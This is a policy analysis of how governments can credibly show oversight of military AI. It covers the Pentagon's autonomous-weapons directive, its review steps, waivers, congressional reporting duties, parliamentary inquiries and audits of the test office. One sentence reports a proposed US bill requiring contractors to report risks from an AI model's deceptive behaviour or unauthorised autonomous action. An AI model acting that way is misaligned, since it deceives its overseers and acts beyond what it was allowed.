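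Because of this uncertainty, if the United States sent another government the 2023 edition today, it would also need to confirm in writing that the edition was still in force on a given date. Foreign readers also cannot tell whether the secret provisions in the annex add safeguards or create exceptions. A state with such an annex could declare publicly that the annex contains no exceptions to the published duties. This would reveal almost nothing, and officials or legislators who had read the annex would know if the declaration was false.

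The fate of the Biden memorandum also shows that publishing a rule does not commit a state to keeping it, because a government can easily withdraw a policy that rests on a president's signature.

People who know the directive disagree about how risky the rewrite is. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would limit the risks if it compressed testing. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

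Once they have the new text, foreign governments can judge the revision for themselves by comparing it carefully with the old one, line by line. The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, described weapons that act without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 edition dropped the word "human", which could be mistaken for a loosening, but its glossary defines an operator as a person. A Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech, a military website, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", which seems right on this point.

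The same entry is worth checking in any new edition. If the Pentagon deleted it, software could arguably count as an operator. A drone that attacked targets chosen by another AI system might then qualify as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review, even though the definition of an autonomous weapon hadn't changed.

The list of responsible organisations needs checking too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to start operating by 1 October 2027, with powers similar to those of an armed service. The 2023 directive gives the main design and testing duties to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command develops its own drones and the update does not add it to that list, outsiders will not know who has to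 test them.

### What other governments publish

Britain comes closest to the American level of detail. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, binds the Ministry of Defence and covers AI in offices and logistics as well as in weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the publication requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States opposes. Such differences make even close allies' texts hard to compare by their key words.

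NATO members adopted a short list of principles in 2021. France's most detailed public text on autonomous weapons is an opinion by the defence ministry's ethics committee. The committee advises against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. Australia's defence scientists published a toolkit, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. Japan's defence ministry has a guideline for developing equipment that uses AI, and India's armed forces have a framework called *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. China's main public text is a diplomatic position paper on military AI.

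The table describes these texts as they stood in 2025, so a receiving state should look for later versions.

| Publisher | Status | Scope | Responsible officials | Procedure or toolkit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Named posts for each duty | Testing and review steps | 2023 |
| United Kingdom, JSP 936 | Binding | All defence AI | A senior officer for responsible AI in each main defence organisation | Risk assessment and assurance over a system's life | 2024 |
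| NATO principles | Political commitment | All defence AI | None in the principles | None in the principles | 2021, revised 2024 |
| France, ethics committee opinion | Advisory | Autonomy in lethal weapons | None with set duties | Recommendations | 2021 |
| Australia, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* | Advisory | All defence AI | None with set duties | Checklist, risk matrix and assurance plan | 2021 |
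| Japan, development guideline | Ministry guideline | Research and development of equipment with AI | Reviewers in the ministry | Sorting by risk, then legal and technical review | 2025 |
| India, trustworthy AI framework | Guidelines | AI for the armed forces | None in the public announcement | Evaluation criteria | 2024 |
| China, position paper | Diplomatic statement | Military AI in general | None | None | 2021 |

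Australia's toolkit contains more usable forms than most directives do, but it is not binding. A blank checklist shows only that someone thought about the right questions. To use the toolkit as evidence, Australia could disclose how many projects had completed an assurance plan and how many had changed their design as a result.

The scope of published rules matters as much as their legal force, because two states could both truthfully certify that they follow their own rules on military AI even though those rules cover quite different activities. The American directive is precise about weapons but leaves out most other military software, while the British publication covers nearly everything. Japan's guideline concerns development, so it offers little evidence about what commanders do with a system afterwards.

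China's entry is the hardest to interpret. China has published no procedure, but its armed forces may have an internal one. A missing directive is also weaker evidence of poor oversight when a government keeps most of its military regulations secret, whatever their quality. If 40% of such governments with sound oversight would publish a directive, compared with 30% of those with sham oversight, the absence of one would lower confidence that the oversight is sound from 50% to about 46%. China could raise that confidence by naming the office that reviews its military AI, which would reveal almost nothing about its weapons.

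## Showing that review bodies decide real cases

Once a state has named the office that reviews its military AI, other governments will want to know whether that office decides real cases. A record of decisions is harder to fabricate than a directive, because each decision involves several reviewers, a developer who wanted a particular outcome and a weapon that later does or doesn't enter service.

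### The American senior review, step by step

Under the 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's directive, an autonomous weapon goes through these steps:

1. The service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior review. Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts some defensive weapons that attack only equipment under an operator's supervision, and some that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Procurement rules must require officials to record the reason for each exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.
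2. If the service is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the Pentagon's policy, procurement, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group also prepares the file for the senior reviewers. Horowitz told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that its job is "to essentially put the paper package together", while the senior officials make the decision.
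3. Before formal development, which follows early research and preliminary design, three officials must approve the weapon. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine the design and the plans, including how the weapon limits risks to anything that isn't a target. They also need a preliminary legal review.
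4. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the research chief. This time they look at test results, training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.
5. If engineers or commanders later make a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it needs both approvals again.

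All three officials must agree, so any one of them can stop a weapon. But in cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials named above can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review.

The exemptions may matter more than the waivers. One covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn says the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". He imagines a robot dog carrying supplies, with an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside.

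### What the Pentagon has said about its cases

In 2019, when the review policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers.

By 2023 officials had stopped answering the question. Human Rights Watch reports that one official told campaigners the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covers, but that the official would not comment on individual systems. Another official told DefenseScoop that reviews under the directive's new edition had started, and that details were "not unclassified". In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing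 lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the armed forces had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no direct official denial.

The refusal to discuss particular weapons is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the department won't give a total. The change since 2019, from answering "none" to declining to answer, will also make outsiders suspect that the number is no longer zero, even if officials have only become more cautious. A state that starts to publish counts should therefore choose a format it can keep using when the numbers are awkward.

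DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* describes a yearly report that Congress now requires from the Pentagon, listing the weapons approved, refused, under review or excused from review. The Pentagon could total these with little extra work, and the four categories are a good template for any state's decision counts.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law, making it harder for a defence secretary to abolish.

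### Who sits on other review bodies

The most common review bodies carry out the weapons reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. They ask whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This question is narrower than whether the weapon is reliable, although reviewers may need test data to answer it.

Few states are known to have such a body. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) refers to "a very limited number" and contains descriptions from nine: the United States, Britain, New Zealand and six other European countries, among them Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and the other eight are fewer than 5% of its more than 170 parties. The true number of states that review their weapons is probably higher, because a government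 can do so without telling anyone. According to a commentary quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, parties to the protocol can ask one another about their procedures. A receiving state that is a party can therefore ask without implying bad faith.

The table compares some of these bodies with three that advise on military AI or on military ethics more broadly. The Belgian, German and Dutch entries date from 2017.

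| Body | Who sits on it | Can it stop a weapon? | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Three top Pentagon officials at each stage | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | The procedure |
| Belgian weapons review commission | Six defence ministry members, including a doctor, with a lawyer in the chair | No, though the ministry usually follows its advice | The procedure; the files are unclassified but restricted |
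| German steering group | Officials from across the defence ministry, led by its lawyers | Its legal finding binds unless overruled, but others decide on procurement | The procedure; the ministry decides on access case by case |
| Dutch advisory commission | A commission and working group within the defence ministry | Yes, once the minister adopts its opinion | The procedure; only officials with a need to know see the opinions |
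| NATO's Data and AI Review Board | Representatives of member states | No | Its mandate and general announcements |
| French defence ethics committee | Officers, officials and outside experts | No | Full opinions on general questions |
| British AI ethics advisory panel | Officials and outside experts | No | Little about its discussions |

In this group, the bodies that can stop a weapon consist of officials from the ministry that wants it, and the two with outside experts only give advice. France's committee can publish full opinions partly because it considers general questions, such as autonomy in lethal weapons, rather than particular weapons. Those opinions don't show that anyone in France has ever refused a weapon. In Britain, a House of Lords committee asked in 2023 for the advisory panel's terms of reference and minutes to be made public. Military lawyers carry out British weapons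 reviews separately from the panel. Australia described its weapons review procedure in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but describing the procedure doesn't show how it has been applied to real cases.

Some details in the European descriptions would help a receiving state more than the formal powers. When the Belgian commission cannot agree, its advice sets out the different opinions, so Belgium could publish how many decisions were split. A body that exists only to approve would rarely have split decisions. Germany also reviews "means of warfare", which it defines as objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities without being weapons. Targeting software could arguably fit that definition but may fall outside the American directive.

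Software makes it harder to decide what counts as a case. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) considers when a tool that keeps learning should trigger a review. If a state reviews only new purchases, its count of cases may leave out the updates that change a weapon most.

### Four levels of disclosure

A state can disclose more about its review body in stages, and both the assurance and the secrecy cost increase as it does so.

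| Disclosure | What it supports | How a sham could imitate it | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate and membership | A body exists and has stated powers | Appoint people who rarely meet | Almost nothing |
| Number of cases each year | The body receives work | Send it easy cases | Roughly how fast weapons are moving through development |
| Approvals, conditions, refusals and waivers | The body can say no, and the ministry doesn't often bypass it | Stage a refusal | How many weapons are coming and how many ran into trouble |
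| Reasons, with secrets removed | Reviewers applied the published standard | Write up an invented case | Possibly a weakness |

The mandate should include who appoints the members, who can dismiss them and how many staff they have. Disclosing budgets also helps. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting its operational test office by two-thirds. That office sits on the working group and oversees much of the testing that the senior reviewers rely on, so a cut of that size could weaken the review even if the directive stayed the same.

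Counts of decisions need a category for conditional approvals. By 2017 the Dutch commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. If the Netherlands published only approvals and refusals, its commission might seem to approve weapons without real scrutiny, even though it had attached conditions to almost everything it approved. The Dutch reviewers also warn a developer early if the answer is likely to be no, so that the developer can withdraw the request or offer an alternative. A count of refusals would not include those withdrawals.

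The reasons given for a decision are the best evidence that reviewers examined the case rather than just signing a form. A redacted entry might read: "Refused before fielding. Trials did not show that trained operators could understand the system's status." This reason matches a specific requirement in the American directive without identifying the weapon. Reasons for a refusal are usually safer to publish than reasons for a condition, because a rival can't exploit weaknesses in a weapon that isn't in service. A condition such as "not for use in heavy rain" reveals a weakness in a weapon that soldiers are using now.

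### Twelve cases

Suppose one state reports that its review body decided 12 cases last year, approving 9, sending 2 back for changes and refusing 1, while another state reports approving all 12 of its cases. The first state's record is better evidence that its review body can refuse a weapon, but how much better depends on what happened before the cases reached review.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a sham body approves everything, except that one in five governments with such a body would stage a rejection for show. A clean record then has an 80% chance of appearing under a sham, and a record with at least one rejection has a 20% chance. (A case sent back counts as a rejection here.)

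Suppose a strict body approves 75% of unfiltered proposals at the first attempt. If the cases are independent, the chance that it approves all 12 is 0.75¹², or about 3%. But if developers consult the reviewers early and fix or drop weak proposals, the same body might approve 95% of the proposals it formally receives. The chance that it approves all 12 is then 0.95¹², or about 54%.

A receiving state that started out 50% confident that the body was real would end up here:

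| Record | If reviewers see unfiltered proposals | If developers filter proposals first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 approved | 4% | 40% |
| At least one case sent back or refused | 83% | 70% |

A record with no rejections is damning if reviewers give no early advice, but only mildly worrying if they do. The American and Dutch systems both resemble the second kind, since the Pentagon's working group advises on likely problems and the Dutch reviewers give early warnings. A state with no rejections can defend its record by also publishing how many proposals developers changed or withdrew after getting advice. It might report that of 20 projects that sought advice, 8 were dropped and 12 won approval.

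The state with the mixed record should keep reporting on the same cases. The two weapons that the body sent back should reappear in later figures as approved, refused or withdrawn, and the refused weapon shouldn't enter service. A government that staged the refusal would have to give up a weapon it wanted or pick one that nobody cared about. Publishing the reasons for the refusal makes it easier to spot a government that picked an unimportant weapon.

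### Pace and padding

Officials may object, with some reason, that even a bare count shows how fast a programme is moving. If the number of reviews before formal development rose from 3 to 15 in a year, a rival could expect many more new weapons some years later. Rivals could infer even from the Pentagon's answer of "none" in 2019 that no weapon subject to senior review had reached formal development without a waiver.

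However, governments often announce the pace of their programmes. DefenseScoop reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of drones within two years, in 2023. She said Replicator systems were not synonymous with autonomous weapons, but a rival would still have learned more from the announcement of the initiative than from a review count.

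A state can also hide the pace while keeping most of the assurance, because the pace shows in yearly totals and the assurance comes mainly from the share of cases that the body changed or refused. If the state publishes a three-year total of 36 cases, with 27 approved, 6 sent back and 3 refused, readers can see that share but not a sudden rise in the final year. The state can also combine reviews before development with reviews before fielding. Very small totals need more care because they may identify a single system.

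The other objection is that a ministry can pad its count with easy cases. It could submit every minor variant separately, or request reviews of harmless systems that are exempt. The American procedure would inflate a count even without bad intent. A weapon normally needs approval twice, so 12 decisions might concern only six weapons. A state should therefore report the number of distinct weapons as well as the number of decisions, and separate new weapons from modified ones.

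A ministry can also protect a clean record by keeping hard cases from its reviewers. States should therefore report the number of exemptions and waivers along with the number of reviews. The American directive already calls for written records of exemptions, so the Pentagon could easily count them. If a state reports 12 reviews, 60 exemptions and 5 waivers, the receiving state should ask about the exemptions first.

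## Reporting to the legislature under a legal duty

A ministry that voluntarily publishes counts of its own reviews can stop as soon as the numbers become embarrassing, but stopping is harder if the law requires it to send them to a legislature by a fixed date. Legislators can compare each report with the previous one and complain in public about what is missing. In some countries they can also withhold funding until they get an answer.

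The US Congress quite often limits spending until the Defense Secretary provides information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the 2026 defence act included a condition that would have withheld a substantial part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until Congress received unedited videos of airstrikes in the Caribbean. Hegseth was due to hand over a video on 17 December 2025, the day the Senate passed the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a larger case, in which the act limits spending on a project for joint command and control across the armed forces until the secretary provides a framework for measuring its progress.

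A legal deadline also makes silence easier to interpret. A state that has never promised figures may withhold them for many reasons, but a state that misses a date set by its own law has broken that law. But outsiders will notice only if someone has to announce whether the ministry met the deadline. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives an example where nobody had to. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. At the end of June, nothing public showed whether the committee existed.

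### The American duties

Three successive National Defense Authorization Acts require the Pentagon to report on Directive 3000.09. Congress passes one of these acts nearly every year and names it after the fiscal year it covers, so the 2026 act dates from December 2025.

Section 251 of the 2024 act covers changes to the directive itself. If the Pentagon quietly issued a new edition on 3 September 2026, the White House's deadline, it had to brief the congressional defence committees by 3 October. A foreign government unsure whether the 2023 edition is still in force can therefore ask whether the Pentagon has briefed Congress on a change. Many legislators and staff would know if the answer was false.

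The U.S. Congress required the yearly report on approvals and refusals in section 1066 of the 2025 act, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. That duty ends on 31 December 2029. In section 1061 of the 2026 act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, Congress added a duty to report waivers more quickly, with no end date.

| Duty | When | Required contents | Form |
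|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the directive (2024 act, section 251) | Within 30 days of a change | What changed and why | Briefing |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (2025 act, section 1066) | By 31 December each year, from 2025 | Weapons approved and weapons excused from review, with dates; weapons under review; weapons refused | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
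| Waivers (2026 act, section 1061) | Within 30 days of a waiver | The reason, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

Under Section 1061, the Pentagon's yearly report must now also list any lethal autonomous weapon that was excused from a legal review, is undergoing one or was refused during one. An excused review should worry a foreign reader more than an ordinary waiver, because it may mean nobody has checked whether the weapon is lawful. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, so the Pentagon had 13 days to add this information to its first report.

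The duties have several gaps that another state could avoid if it copied them:

- The yearly report has no list of exempted weapons, so Congress would not learn from it how often the armed services decide that a weapon needs no senior review.
- It has no list of withdrawn weapons either. A weapon under review one year could simply vanish the next.
- Section 1066 does not define "lethal". The Pentagon could perhaps leave out a weapon designed to destroy radars, even if people are usually standing near them.
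- The defence secretary decides how far back the first report goes.
- Nobody has to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. They suggest requiring a notice of each extension and regular updates on open-ended waivers.

The last gap could keep long-running waivers out of later reports. Suppose the Pentagon waives review of a drone for six months in March 2027 and then keeps extending the waiver. Congress gets a notice in April and sees the drone in that December's report. The 2028 report covers only the period since the previous one, so it may leave the drone out even though the waiver is still in force. A better report would list every waiver in force.

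These duties also do not cover most software that only proposes targets. Another section of the 2026 act partly covers it by requiring the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems against a standard framework by January 2028. A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. A targeting tool with 300 users could therefore fall outside both the directive and the assessment. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

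### The first yearly report

The first section 1066 report was due by the end of 2025. Basumallik and colleagues, writing seven months after the deadline, describe the duty but don't mention a delivered report. Foreign governments should treat its delivery as unconfirmed unless the Pentagon or one of the committees tells them when it was delivered.

The law does not require publication, and the committees can keep even an unclassified report to themselves. The first report, if it exists, had probably not become public by March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still treated it as unconfirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons. A published list of approvals or reviews would have settled that question. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

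The United States could remove most of this doubt by publishing the date each report reached the committees. Those dates would probably be of little use to a rival.

### The 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would write the existing review process into law and add further requirements. The Arms Control Association reports that autonomous weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to run an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

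Such records would let investigators check an officer's account of an attack against what the weapon's software did. Publishing them would be dangerous because they could show a rival how to make the software mistake a tank for something else. The Pentagon could still tell other states that the records exist, how long it keeps them and who may read them.

The U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which contains the committee's draft, would also require large AI contractors to tell the defence secretary within 72 hours about an acute national security risk, including one arising from a model's deceptive behaviour or unauthorised autonomous action. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

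The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and the new policy would need procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop the use of force. The Senate version doesn't directly address waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues think this leaves it unclear whether the Pentagon could keep issuing them.

A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make the Pentagon publish any revision of its ethical principles for AI at least 30 days before it took effect. The existing duty to report changes to Directive 3000.09 is weaker because it allows the Pentagon to brief Congress privately, after the change.

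The 2027 defence bill had apparently not become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group in Washington. In the Senate, a motion to open debate failed on 14 July because it needed three-fifths and the vote was 50 to 46 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). In September, POGO expected the two chambers to start negotiating a common text, possibly using a Senate committee's draft in place of a bill passed by the full Senate. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) summary of the spending bill it drafted in November, still cited the defence act by its Senate bill number.

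The AI provisions do not seem to have held up the bill. Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026) attributes the vote to the war and growth in defence spending. The committee's Republican majority had also accepted AI language that came largely from Democrats. So the provisions have a reasonable chance of surviving in some form, but the United States couldn't honestly include them in a certification yet.

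Legislatures can also repeal reporting duties. The Senate bill has a section headed "Repeals of existing reporting requirements", and defence bills are so long that a foreign embassy could overlook it. A receiving state that relies on a reporting duty should check every year that it is still law.

### Inquiries in Britain and Germany

A parliament can also investigate on its own initiative. In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, appointed a committee solely to investigate AI in weapon systems. The committee took evidence from ministers, officers and outside experts, and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. By convention, the government replies to such reports in writing. In its reply in February 2024, the government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons.

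A foreign government can learn from a refusal like this, but not from a directive, that Britain considered a definition and decided against having one. It therefore needs to ask which weapons a British statement about "autonomous weapons" covers. The transcripts also show how well officials could explain their rules to sceptical questioners, which is difficult to rehearse.

The Lords committee had no right to yearly figures and ceased to exist after it reported. The House of Commons Defence Committee returned to military AI in January 2025, but mainly to ask whether the ministry had the skills and capacity to develop it. A certifying state could offer both the regular figures that the American system is better at producing, at least on paper, and the more extensive public reasoning that the British inquiry produced.

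Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, is a useful model for handling secret material. By law, its reports to Parliament must state whether they omit anything on security grounds, and the published versions mark cuts with asterisks so readers can see where the gaps are. If a public report on military AI leaves out secret paragraphs without marking the cuts, readers may not realise that anything is missing.

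Governing parties usually control parliamentary committees, so Article 45a of Germany's constitution lets a quarter of the defence committee's members force it to open an inquiry. German soldiers can also write directly to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who reports to parliament every year. A drone operator whose unit had skipped its training could therefore tell someone outside the ministry. This channel provides some of the better evidence available for the claim that rules are followed in practice, while directives and review counts provide little.

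### Using a report without reading it

If a state tells a rival that its parliament receives a secret annual report on military AI, the rival can find out whether the law requires the report, when the ministry delivered it, what the public part contains and how the members who read it reacted. The rival will never see the names of the weapons.

A report with a classified annex works best if the totals go in the public text and the names go in the annex. The public text might state that the ministry delivered the report on 18 December, that it covers the year to 30 November, and that reviewers approved three weapons, refused one and were still reviewing five. It could also state that one waiver was in force and that officials exempted 22 weapons, each named in the annex. Publishing these totals would reveal little, although totals this small may need the three-year grouping described in the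 previous section. Notices about individual waivers need more care, because a rival can combine a description of one weapon with other disclosures to uncover secrets.

A ministry could abuse this format by sending a one-page letter that refers readers to the annex for everything. The American laws would not clearly prevent this, because they require an unclassified report and allow an annex but set no minimum for what must stay outside the annex. For waivers, the secretary decides whether an annex is necessary. A receiving state should therefore compare the public part from year to year and ask why any total has disappeared.

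Legislators' reactions to a report are harder to stage than the report itself, because legislators have their own ambitions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. A foreign government should find this mildly reassuring, even though it may look bad for American oversight, because it shows that members complain when they are unhappy. If they later raise no objection to a report, their silence is stronger evidence that they were satisfied with it.

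Suppose opposition members read the annex and are free to say whether it satisfied them. Suppose also, for illustration, that 15% of states with real oversight would face a public complaint, against 50% of states with sham oversight. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the oversight is real should become 63% confident if there is no complaint and 23% confident if there is one.

### Weak legislatures

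Now suppose that every reader belongs to the minister's party, or risks prison for discussing the report. Complaints might then follow in 5% of states with real oversight and 10% of states with sham oversight. If nobody complained, the receiving state's confidence that the oversight is real would rise only from 50% to 51%. The report may be identical in both cases, so the receiving state needs to know who reads it, which parties they belong to and what they may say afterwards. A certification should include this information, none of which is sensitive.

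A majority can also be independent but too small to enforce anything. More senators voted for debating the 2027 bill than against it, but the debate didn't happen. A duty that is already law is more durable than a committee's threat to legislate because it doesn't need a new majority each year.

Legislators who must keep secrets can sometimes still warn the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not explain what he meant. Two years later, leaked documents revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Foreign analysts should take such hints seriously, but they can't count on getting them, because Wyden's warning took unusual persistence and most of his colleagues gave no warning.

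A state could make this depend less on courage. Its law could allow the senior member from each party, after reading the annex, to publish one of three agreed sentences saying that the report was complete, that it was incomplete, or that the member could not tell. The ministry would have no say in which sentence a member chose. The sentences would reveal nothing about any weapon to a rival. A government with sham oversight would need opposition members to lie in order to have every party call the report complete.

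None of this helps much where the ruling party chooses the legislators. A one-party state can easily pass a reporting law, and its assembly will accept whatever it receives, so a report is about as likely to exist whether or not the oversight is real. Such a state could still promise to send the totals directly to the receiving state every 31 December, in a format agreed beforehand. The receiving state could not compel delivery, but it could compare each set of totals with the last and would know the next day if one was late.

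## Publishing audits, inspector general reports and accident investigations

Legislators can usually only read a ministry's reports, while auditors can open the files, interview staff and check the figures. Published audits can therefore support the two hardest of the five claims, that the state tested its systems to the standard and that its forces follow the rules when using them.

### Outside auditors and inside inspectors

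External auditors answer to the legislature. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Israel have similar offices. A defence minister cannot dismiss the head of such an office or choose what it examines.

An inspector general works inside the ministry. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and can be dismissed by the president. The office calls itself DoD OIG, or DoW OIG since the Pentagon adopted "Department of War" as a second name in September 2025.

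Inspectors are often closer to operations and need not wait for a request from parliament. DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration* reports that the Pentagon's inspectors chose on their own initiative to evaluate Maven, the AI programme behind its targeting platform. But inspectors are easier to stop. American law lets the defence secretary block an inspector general's inquiry into operational plans or intelligence for national security reasons, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. A state whose minister has such a power could disclose how often the minister used it each year without revealing anything about its weapons.

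Some inspectors already publish something similar. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, has its own Office of Inspector General (OIG). NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) states that the agency did not try to interfere with the office's independence between April and September 2025. NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) has a heading for cases in which officials refused to help. If a later report omitted that heading, readers would know to ask why.

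### From secret files to a public report

An American audit of secret work goes through roughly five steps:

1. The inspectors announce their subject and objective. In a June 2026 memo, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), they asked for two contacts within five days, one who knew the department's AI policy and one senior executive or general.
2. Staff with security clearances read the files. The memo cites a law that entitles inspectors to any personnel and materials they consider necessary.
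3. The ministry reads a draft, corrects errors and responds to each recommendation.
4. Officials identify the secrets in the text, and the watchdog publishes whatever is left.
5. The watchdog follows up its recommendations. DoD OIG calls a recommendation "resolved" once the ministry has agreed to act or proposed a remedy, and "closed" only after inspectors have verified the work. A foreign reader could easily mistake "resolved" for "done".

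Even broad legal rights of access can fail, because auditors can't ask for files they don't know exist. Airforce Technology reports that the British defence ministry did not brief its external auditor about a serious leak of data on Afghans until 2025, when a court order keeping the leak secret ended.

Countries handle the fourth step differently. In May 2026 the Dutch audit office published its yearly audit of the defence ministry and put a confidential annex in a reading room open only to members of parliament, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Jaarverslag en slotwet Ministerie van Defensie 2025* (2026). In Israel, a parliamentary subcommittee decides which parts of defence audits the public may see, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *The State Comptroller's Annual Audit Report* (2025). Israel can also withhold a whole audit. The State Comptroller's *Audit of Aerial Defense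 in the Defense Establishment* (2025) gives the public little more than the subject and the legal basis for secrecy. Even this has some value because it shows that someone outside the ministry examined the subject.

### The 2026 review of the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, saying they would remove redundant functions and save $300 million a year. A Senate committee asked for a review, which GAO published as *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

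From January to June 2026 the auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials in the test office, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service. They also read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor that managed the test data. They briefed congressional staff in May, gave the Pentagon a draft, incorporated its technical comments and published the report on 30 June.

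| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The units in the May 2025 column add up to only 89, perhaps because GAO's breakdown leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times (2026) reports that two directorates disappeared. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so fewer people than posts were lost.

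The office oversaw between 237 and 266 weapon programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, and 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, but others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The Army's new rifle was among the programmes removed, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost four.

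Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge how a drone behaves under jamming. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on the contract stopped, and it had less secure space for classified work. Its list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track procurement route, and staff feared that the armed services might use that route to avoid tests.

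GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops. Much of its evidence about the effects came from staff who had reason to dislike the cuts, since their colleagues had just lost their jobs. The staffing figures don't depend on these opinions and are the most useful part for a foreign reader.

Congress had also given the test office 60 days from the 2026 spending law to report on the reorganisation's effects. Outsiders know that the office had not done so by May 2026 because GAO checked.

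The public text of Directive 3000.09, including its testing duties, did not change between May 2025 and January 2026. A foreign government that relied on it would not have known that the office that oversees much of the testing had lost almost two-thirds of its civilian posts. A rival learns something from the audit about where American testing may be thin, but not which weapons have faults.

### Audits of defence AI

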